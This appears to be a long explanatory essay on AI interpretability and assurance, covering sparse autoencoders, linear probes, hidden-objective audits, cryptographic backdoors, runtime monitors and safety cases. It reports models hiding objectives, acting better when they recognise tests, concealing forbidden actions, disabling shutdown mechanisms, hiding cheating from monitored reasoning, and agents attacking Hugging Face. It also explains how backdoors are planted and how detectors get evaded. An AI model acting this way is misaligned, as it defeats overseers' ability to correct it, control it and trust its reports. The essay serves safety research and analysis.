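Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for listing the concepts in a network. For each token, a layer of a language model produces a list of activations, x, which may contain several thousand numbers. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list, f, which often has around 100,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

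f = ReLU(Ax + b)

rebuilt x = Df + c

Training adjusts the numbers in A, b, D and c to make the following total as small as possible:

(squared error in the rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

Researchers choose λ to balance the error term, which rewards accuracy, against the other term, which rewards using few entries. Each entry in f has its own direction in the space of activations, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. The autoencoder doesn't name these concepts, so a person or, more often, another language model has to look at the texts that make an entry active and guess what they have in common.

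Nanda points out that researchers want directions they can interpret, but the autoencoder's training rewards directions that are seldom active, and these are not always the same. Suppose a model represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is elephant". Training penalises the autoencoder more for using both directions on the word "elephant" than for using one. The autoencoder can avoid the extra penalty by including the E in the "elephant" direction and keeping the other direction off. The direction that seems to represent words starting with E then leaves out "elephant" and perhaps a few others. Someone who used a direction labelled "dangerous chemicals" as an alarm could miss particular chemicals for the same reason. Nanda says newer designs reduce this problem but have not solved it.

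Autoencoders also miss many concepts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most. Nobody can check such an estimate on a real model, because nobody has a full list of its features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

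Another test casts doubt on the features that autoencoders do find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. For each autoencoder, they had a language model write explanations of 100 sampled features, then tested whether a language model could use each explanation to tell which words would activate the feature.

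In many cases, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The difference was larger for the smallest models. In a control experiment where the same word produced different random numbers each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

It is not clear why the random networks produced readable features. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may have patterns that survive scrambling by random weights, or that random networks may strengthen or even create such patterns. Many of the random networks' features responded to just one word or part of a word. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. This did not happen in the random networks, so Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models reflect what the models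 learned. But a high average score does not show that researchers have found those features, let alone all of them.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders performed worse than a linear probe, a much simpler method, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe works much like a single extra neuron. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Developers train it on activations they have labelled as harmful or harmless.

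The probes worked well even on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that models often still represented a request as harmful even when a jailbreak had led them to comply with it. He cautioned that few people had yet had a chance to try to fool the probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders on tasks where they had at first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data.

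As a result, the Google DeepMind team gave lower priority to basic research on autoencoders. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described the team's wider shift from trying to understand models completely to choosing tasks that it could measure on current models and connect to a particular safety goal.

Probes are less helpful for behaviour that nobody has foreseen, such as emergent misalignment before it was discovered, because developers have to know what they are looking for before they can label examples. Nanda thinks autoencoders are still useful for finding things researchers did not know to look for, which the researchers can then test in other ways.

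### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting something in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, documents in its training data claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate where it did not belong. They also trained it not to admit to its objective.

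Four teams then searched the model for anything worrying, without knowing what the objective was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and didn't find it. Nanda reports that the winning team had a sparse autoencoder, and that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the West Coast had started work.

This is good evidence that access to more than a model's answers helps, but it doesn't show how much of the help came from looking inside. The team that failed lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the training documents described the flaws the model had learned to exploit. The teams also investigated only one model, with a deliberately planted objective. An objective that emerged by accident might leave no such documents.

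A simpler exercise, which Nanda supervised, used a model that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Several techniques, including autoencoders and methods that used only the model's text, recovered the word fairly often. One text-only method is to write the beginning of a confession for the model and let it continue.

These exercises measure how often auditors find something that is there, which determines how reassuring it is when they find nothing. Suppose auditors initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that their methods find 75% of such objectives and never raise false alarms. If they find nothing, the remaining chance is:

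(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) = 2.7%

To reduce it to one in 10,000, their methods would need to find about 99.9% of hidden objectives. A test with four teams and one model cannot establish a detection rate that high, and the rate for planted objectives may not apply to ones that arise naturally.

Developers have also used internal evidence to make their ordinary tests more informative. Anthropic identified directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations associated with recognising a test and suppressed them, which is a simple form of steering (changing a model's activations as it runs). The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results had partly depended on recognising that it was being tested. Nanda cites this work as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

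Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) used evidence from inside the model to interpret rare incidents in which early versions did something forbidden and then tried to hide it. Features associated with concealment were active during these incidents, which made an innocent mistake a less likely explanation. The researchers were looking for signs that concealment was present, and they knew where to look because the model had already misbehaved.

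### How much assurance should anyone expect?

In his essay, Amodei hoped for a kind of brain scan for models that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bet strongly that researchers would achieve this within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

He argued that behaviour is a poor guide to whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would behave well when it mattered. He compared relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers might reveal something, but nobody would depend on them.

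In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) agrees that a model's behaviour can mislead but denies that looking inside the model avoids the problem. He thinks people who reject behavioural tests for this reason overlook equally deep problems with interpretability, such as superposition and errors in its tools. He once believed interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He now thinks no current approach is likely to achieve this for AI far more capable than people.

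Nanda still recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. If tests missed 10% of dangerous models and inspection missed 30%, the two together would miss only 3%, provided their failures were independent. But if inspection failed on every model that the tests missed, the two together would still miss 10%. Nanda hopes that the two kinds of evidence will fail in different cases.

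Developers could lose this benefit if they trained a model not to trigger their own detector. The model might stop deceiving people, or it might start representing deception in a way the detector cannot recognise. Nanda reports that OpenAI found a similar effect, in which a model trained to keep signs of cheating out of its written reasoning continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it.

Reading a model's written reasoning and testing changes to its instructions can sometimes explain worrying behaviour better than looking inside the model. In one demonstration, models that had been told they were about to be shut down sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Nanda's colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning, without examining their activations, and suspected that they were confused about which instruction took priority. When he told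 them that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, they stopped resisting.

It is too early to judge Amodei's main forecast, since even the shorter of his two periods runs until 2030. The goal for 2027 is now close, and results since his essay have been mixed. Autoencoders have been less useful than many researchers hoped, although probes and steering have proved useful in practice. If independent researchers confirm Cammarata's neuron audit, that would strengthen Amodei's case. But investigators trying to explain the 2026 attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on what the agents had written.

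Amodei himself worried that AI would advance too quickly for interpretability to keep up. Nanda is also unsure of his forecast, partly because large numbers of AI systems might one day do the research and find something people have missed.

### Behaviour that someone has hidden on purpose

A theorem limits what inspection can achieve, however good the tools become. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir consider a company that trains a model for a customer and secretly adds a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can then change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

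One of their methods uses digital signatures, which people normally use to prove who sent a message. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one. The company adds a check that looks for a valid signature in the fine details of the input and changes the model's answer if it finds one. Testers would have practically no chance of producing a valid signature by accident, so no feasible amount of testing would reveal the backdoor. Someone who read the weights might still find the check, but could not work out how to trigger it.

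The other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works for some simple networks in which the first layer's weights are random and training sets only the later ones. The company draws the random weights from a distribution that looks like an ordinary bell curve in many dimensions, but whose values cluster at regular intervals along one secret direction. In one version, each neuron computes a cosine, and a small shift of the input along the secret direction reverses the sign of nearly every neuron's output, which reverses the model's answer.

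The proof shows that anyone who could efficiently tell the altered network from an unaltered one could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Nobody has proved that the problem is intractable, but if it is, no efficient method of inspection, including future ones, can reliably detect every such backdoor.

The result also means that any general method for certifying that networks resist small changes to their inputs must reject some robust networks, approve some vulnerable ones or take an impractical amount of time. Almost every input to the altered network has a close neighbour that produces the wrong answer. An unaltered network might have no such weakness, but no efficient test can tell the two apart.

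These results do not show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors. In the proof, a person chooses a secret key and deliberately draws the weights from a special distribution. Ordinary training adjusts weights to reduce errors, and there is no obvious reason it would arrive at that distribution or build a check for signatures. The proof for the hidden direction also covers only certain simple networks, not large language models. The work gives customers a good reason to care who trained their model, but little evidence about how often dangerous behaviour arises by accident or how well it would be hidden.

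### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to predict a model's behaviour from its weights without a person having to understand every part. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that the goal is to estimate the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from some source, where M(x) is the model's output and C is a detector that flags catastrophes. If C gives 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, this average is the probability of a catastrophe.

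In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests in 2026 might include almost no inputs that trigger the change, but such inputs would be common in 2032. Hilton argues that methods that use a model's internals are more promising here than those that use only its behaviour. He and Wu had already tried some of these methods on small trained transformers, but searching for dangerous inputs worked better. According to *ARC progress update*, ARC refocused its research in 2025 on the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling.

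A single neuron shows how this could work. Suppose it has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, which each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that it computes:

ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 5)

The weighted sum 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ also follows a bell curve with a mean of 0, and its variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron is active only when this sum is above 5, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. With a million random samples, there is about a 75% chance of never seeing the neuron active.

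The calculation gets harder in later layers, because the output of a ReLU neuron no longer follows a bell curve. ARC's algorithm starts by treating the activations as if they followed one, then tracks the most important departures from that curve as it works through the network.

The Alignment Research Center published its latest results in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), which covers networks with random weights and plain layers of neurons, without the attention used in language models. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the paper's algorithm estimated the average output more accurately than random sampling did with the same amount of arithmetic. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

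The advantage was even greater for rare events. The algorithm could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as a million samples would need. A million samples would have only about a 1% chance of including such an event.

However, these networks are untrained, and the algorithm depends on their weights being random. Training creates patterns in the weights that the algorithm does not track, and those patterns produce the behaviour that developers want to predict. ARC suspects that it could update the algorithm gradually as a network trains, so that the algorithm tracks the relevant patterns, but has not yet shown that this works. The algorithm is also often slower than sampling in practice, because ARC has not tried to make it run efficiently on real hardware. To encourage other approaches, ARC has set up a contest with more than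 $150,000 in prizes, according to the Substack writer jamesrahenry.

ARC's executive director, who rejoined the organisation in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a set of randomly generated maths problems, but cannot yet predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has a good explanation. ARC's plan also requires that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he gives this less than an even chance. The backdoors that Goldwasser and her colleagues describe do not refute the claim that finding explanations is not much harder, because a person with a secret key creates them and training does not have to find them. He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers'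 work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

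## Can a system be trusted at its extremes without being understood?

People already depend on many things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies some patients' moods. Passengers trust pilots without knowing how their brains work. If good results are enough in these cases, developers may not have to wait for interpretability researchers to explain a large model before relying on it.

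### The argument from reliability

The best-known version of this argument comes from medicine. A randomised trial can show that a drug helps patients even if the theory behind it is wrong or missing. A convincing theory can also lead to harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. On this view, a hospital that rejects an accurate diagnostic program only because nobody can explain it will miss diseases it could have caught.

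Some critics call this preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends it on practical grounds, arguing that clinicians may choose interpretable systems over more accurate black boxes, and that an accurate program is no use if doctors ignore it.

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives the argument from reliability a more general form. It starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes the next cup more likely to be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one.

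Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They give four grounds for considering a simulation reliable:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis looks at whether differently constructed models agree.
- The simulation, or others like it, may have a history of success.
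- Experts may vouch for it, though this is weak evidence by itself.

They also want reasons to trust each of these grounds, and admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

Only part of this support carries over to a learned model. A computer may do a network's arithmetic perfectly, but no equation defines a good answer to a medical question. Comparing models is useful mainly when they disagree. The copies of ResNet-50 often disagreed about unusual pictures, which would have warned anyone who compared them. But several Go programs had the same blind spot for rings of stones, so their agreement about such a position would not have been evidence that they were right.

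### When one error outweighs a good record

Paul Humphreys objected that a process with a high success rate is not reliable if its rare errors are bad enough. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with a program that identifies criminal suspects from their faces. One wrong identification would barely change an excellent success rate, but it could send an innocent person to prison. Humphreys thinks one such error can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

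Durán replies that the answer depends on what caused the error. A random fault need not count against the program. Running the program again under the same conditions can help to identify such a fault, because a systematic error will probably recur. If conditions have changed, for example because people have started wearing surgical masks, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.

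Rerunning a query is a poor test of a language model whose answers vary at random. Suppose a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer. Someone who saw that answer and tried again would almost certainly get a safe one. They might dismiss the first as bad luck, but the model would still occasionally give other users the dangerous answer.

Durán's point about changed circumstances is more convincing, but in making it he concedes most of what matters for tail behaviour. A good record supports trust only while circumstances stay similar, and someone has to notice when they don't. Masks are easy to notice, but Durán also describes a less obvious case. NarxCare, a program that flags possible misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. The people who judged the program reliable had not considered that possibility.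 Durán relies on doctors and scientists to question surprising results in such cases, and he accepts that his conditions probably do not cover every serious error.

### How well the comparisons hold up

Medicines have failed in this way too. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and it seemed unusually safe because even large overdoses rarely killed anyone. But it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy, a danger that doctors could not have inferred from its good record with other patients.

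Trials can also miss rare side effects. By the rule of three, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect 1 patient in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. This works partly because the drug stays the same. Aspirin, for example, is the same molecule it was in 1900. But a company may replace a language model within months, and the ResNet-50 copies showed that even retraining with the same data and code can change how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Much of the old model's record is then of little use for predicting the new one's extreme behaviour.

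People trust each other based on more than past records. They know from long experience how others go wrong when tired, drunk, frightened or greedy, and they recognise some of the signs. They have no comparable experience with a program that plays Go better than any human but loses to a trick an amateur would spot.

People with good records occasionally do terrible things. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, the European aviation regulator recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, which would limit what one pilot could do alone, whatever his state of mind.

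People also tend to fail separately, while copies of one model can fail together. Suppose 10,000 clinics each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error each day. If the errors are independent, there will be about one a day across all the clinics. If the clinics all use the same program, and the error depends on something they share, such as the date, there might be no errors for 27 years and then 10,000 on the same day. The average is the same, but hospitals could cope with one error a day much more easily than with 10,000 at once.

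Defenders of opaque models can reply that software has advantages too. Testers can put a model through millions of simulated emergencies, including some too dangerous to stage with people. They can reproduce the exact conditions of a failure and send a repair to every copy. A widely used model also handles more cases in a day than a doctor sees in a lifetime. These advantages matter a great deal for ordinary cases and foreseeable emergencies, but much less for situations nobody thought to simulate.

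In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. This distinction seems sensible, because a doctor can reject a program's bizarre suggestion if she actually checks it, while a program that acts alone needs some other limit.

### Readable models and responsible owners

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that people must usually choose between accuracy and understanding. She finds that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of past offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results helped much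 more, because it helped researchers find mistakes in the data.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person. If people enter 1% of them incorrectly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that a learned model with three rules is equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three.

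Anyone can work out what this model will do in a new case. For example, it would predict that a 95-year-old with four past offences will be arrested. A judge who read the rules could see that the prediction was absurd before any such person came to court.

Rudin also warns against keeping the black box and adding a second model to explain it. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that 10% could include all the unusual cases.

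Her argument is strong for bail, loans and similar decisions, where a developer who uses an opaque model should have to show that a readable one would do worse. It helps much less with language models, because nobody has a readable model that can hold a conversation or write a long program.

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, focuses on the people who choose to use opaque systems. Anyone who deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can ask why. Kroll writes that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, but they must still meet a standard of care, and he thinks that using inadequate technology should likewise count as malpractice.

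Kroll wants organisations to disclose their assumptions, design choices and grounds for believing that a system is adequate, but he does not insist that anyone explain each output. AISI did much of this after its 2026 incident. It could not fully explain its agents' behaviour, but it published its reasons for accepting the risk, so outsiders can criticise them.

Kroll is right that opacity is no excuse, but a company can document all its decisions and accept full responsibility for a model without knowing how often the model will do something extreme. In that case, his standard of care seems to require the company either to keep the model away from uses where an extreme error would be disastrous or to limit the damage by other means.

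### Limits outside the model

Engineers often control a system they cannot fully verify by surrounding it with simpler parts that they can verify. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers first proposed it as a way to test new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple controller performs less well but can keep the machine safe, and a monitor determines when the simple controller should take over.

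Suppose a neural network drives a delivery robot along a hospital corridor at 2 metres per second, and a monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every half second. The brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. But if the monitor triggered the brakes only once the obstacle was within 2 metres, the robot could hit it, because the robot travels 1 metre between checks.

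The monitor has to allow for the worst command the network could give before the next check. If the motor can add 2 metres per second every second, the robot could travel 1.25 metres in the next half second and reach 3 metres per second. It would then need another 4.5 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore apply the brakes whenever it measures less than 5.75 metres of clear corridor.

This rule works whatever the network does, so nobody has to explain the network. But it depends on the sensor, motor and brakes working, and on nobody stepping out in front of the robot. If a wet floor halved the braking, the robot would need 10.25 metres to stop.

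Some fighter aircraft protect human pilots in a similar way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, whose backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The system has to predict the aircraft's path, but it doesn't have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken.

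The drawback is that engineers must verify the backup, the monitor and the switch very thoroughly. A provably safe backup can also be difficult to build, according to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). The paper's alternative design allows even the backup controller to be wrong, because the system checks each escape plan while the machine is running and keeps the last one that passed.

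A cap is simpler still, although the heating controller example showed that a cap on power does not prevent the system from supplying too little. Caps also have to apply to the right quantity. A shopping agent limited to £100 per purchase could still spend £1 million in 10,000 purchases, while a limit of £500 a day bounds each customer's daily loss. Knight Capital's runaway program sent out an enormous number of orders, so limiting the size of each order would not have been enough.

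Stock exchanges limit losses by halting trading. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index during the day normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The rule depends only on the price, so it applies whether the cause is a panic, a war or a faulty program. Shorter pauses can also help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in one important futures market gave traders time to return, and prices began to recover.

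A limit can also change the behaviour it is meant to contain. China introduced market-wide trading halts on 4 January 2016, and they closed the market early that day and again on 7 January. Investors apparently hurried to sell before the next halt could stop them, and the regulator suspended the scheme after four days.

### What such limits need

The delivery robot is an easy case because its monitor can measure the distance to an obstacle, its brakes have time to work, and it is usually safe once stopped. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, such a design is meant to restrict the learned controller's authority to times when the safety assumptions hold. Open-ended text generation and computer use often lack a measurable boundary, enough time to intervene, or a safe point at which to stop.

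No instrument measures how close a conversation is to producing dangerous advice. Word lists and language-model judges are as unsatisfactory for this purpose as they are in proofs. Robots can have the same difficulty if they need a neural network to recognise a person in a camera image.

The time to intervene can also be short. An agent can delete a file or send a confidential email in a fraction of a second, and a monitor that detects the action afterwards cannot undo the sending of the email. A developer can allow more time by delaying messages or keeping copies of deleted files, but this makes the agent slower and less convenient.

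Stopping is not always safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave some of them missing. When Ariane 5's guidance units shut down, the rocket had no safe fallback.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the possible failures of language-model agents are too open-ended to list in advance. It proposes separate checks, each made when the information it needs becomes available. In its example, a carer tells a robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the request and the rules. The second checks whether the robot is approved to act in current conditions, and blocks a visit to Room 15 because of a medical procedure there. The third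 controls the robot's movements as it goes.

If each layer's guarantee holds 99% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related, because the failure rates add up to at most 3%. But this calculation requires knowing how often each guarantee holds, and Bensalem and colleagues list estimating that from agents' records as an open problem. They also list turning an instruction such as "do not disturb" into something a program can check.

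Some limits on computer use are much easier to state. A bank can refuse payments above a daily total, and an agent usually cannot change a database without a password for it. But a limit has to hold in practice, and the block on internet access in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation did not.

### Safeguards that fail together

A second safeguard is useful only to the extent that it works when the first fails. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear power, where the main concern about digital controls is a software fault that every identical copy shares. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy is still vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components.

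A small overlap in what two monitors miss can remove most of the benefit of using both. Suppose each misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one in a million. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness, both will miss about one in 10,000, 100 times as many. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would hardly change this.

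Safeguards that all rely on the same language model are an obvious concern. A developer might use one copy of the model to do a task, a second to check the plan and a third to review the result. The copies have different instructions but the same weights, so wording that misleads one may mislead them all. Using models from different companies should help, but they may have learned from much of the same text.

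For this reason, a crude safeguard that works differently can be more useful than another sophisticated one. A spending limit cannot detect fraud, but it blocks any payment above the limit, however the request is worded. Developers would still need evidence that their safeguards fail independently, and Butler and Finelli found that this can be impractical to establish by testing alone.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

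A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kroll describes such documents as attempts to convince a sceptical expert. They can combine different kinds of evidence, and a critic can see which step to attack.

For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it will not hit a stationary obstacle at speed. This depends on the sensor detecting the obstacle, the monitor applying the brakes in time and the brakes working. The evidence could be field tests for the sensor, a mathematical proof for the monitor and inspection records for the brakes. If the chance of failure in an hour is at most 1 in 100,000 for the sensor and 1 in a million each for the monitor and the brakes, the total is at most 1.2 in 100,000. Most of that comes from the sensor, so a better proof about the monitor would reduce the total only slightly.

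*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case that Google DeepMind could make about the misuse of its models. One is an inability case, an argument that a model lacks the skill to cause a particular harm. The developer can make this argument without explaining why the model would choose not to cause the harm, but the tests must be good enough to reveal the skill if the model has it.

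If the model does have the skill, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient, using evidence from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat them. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may put in much more effort. They say that these tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this to the overall risk.

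Aviation regulators have gone further in specifying what they would accept for learned components. The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained model works well enough on new cases. *GURU* notes that aviation guidance also calls for independent verification.

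EASA therefore accepts evidence about the data, the training process and the model's performance in place of a full account of what the weights do. It expects that developers may not be able to explain the model's inner workings well enough, and asks them to control the remaining risk in other ways. It still asks for some explanation, because pilots need enough information to use the system's output properly and investigators need to work out what happened after an accident.

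This approach depends mainly on the stated operating conditions. The developers of a camera system that finds runways could specify the weather, light and types of runway, and have the system hand over to the pilot in any other conditions. The developers of a general chatbot have no comparable list, since people can ask it about anything.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases before frontier training, the training of the most capable models. Such a case cannot include an explanation or even a test of the new model, because the model does not exist yet. Its evidence would have to come from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and limits on the computers and networks it could reach. Those limits matter well before release, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated.
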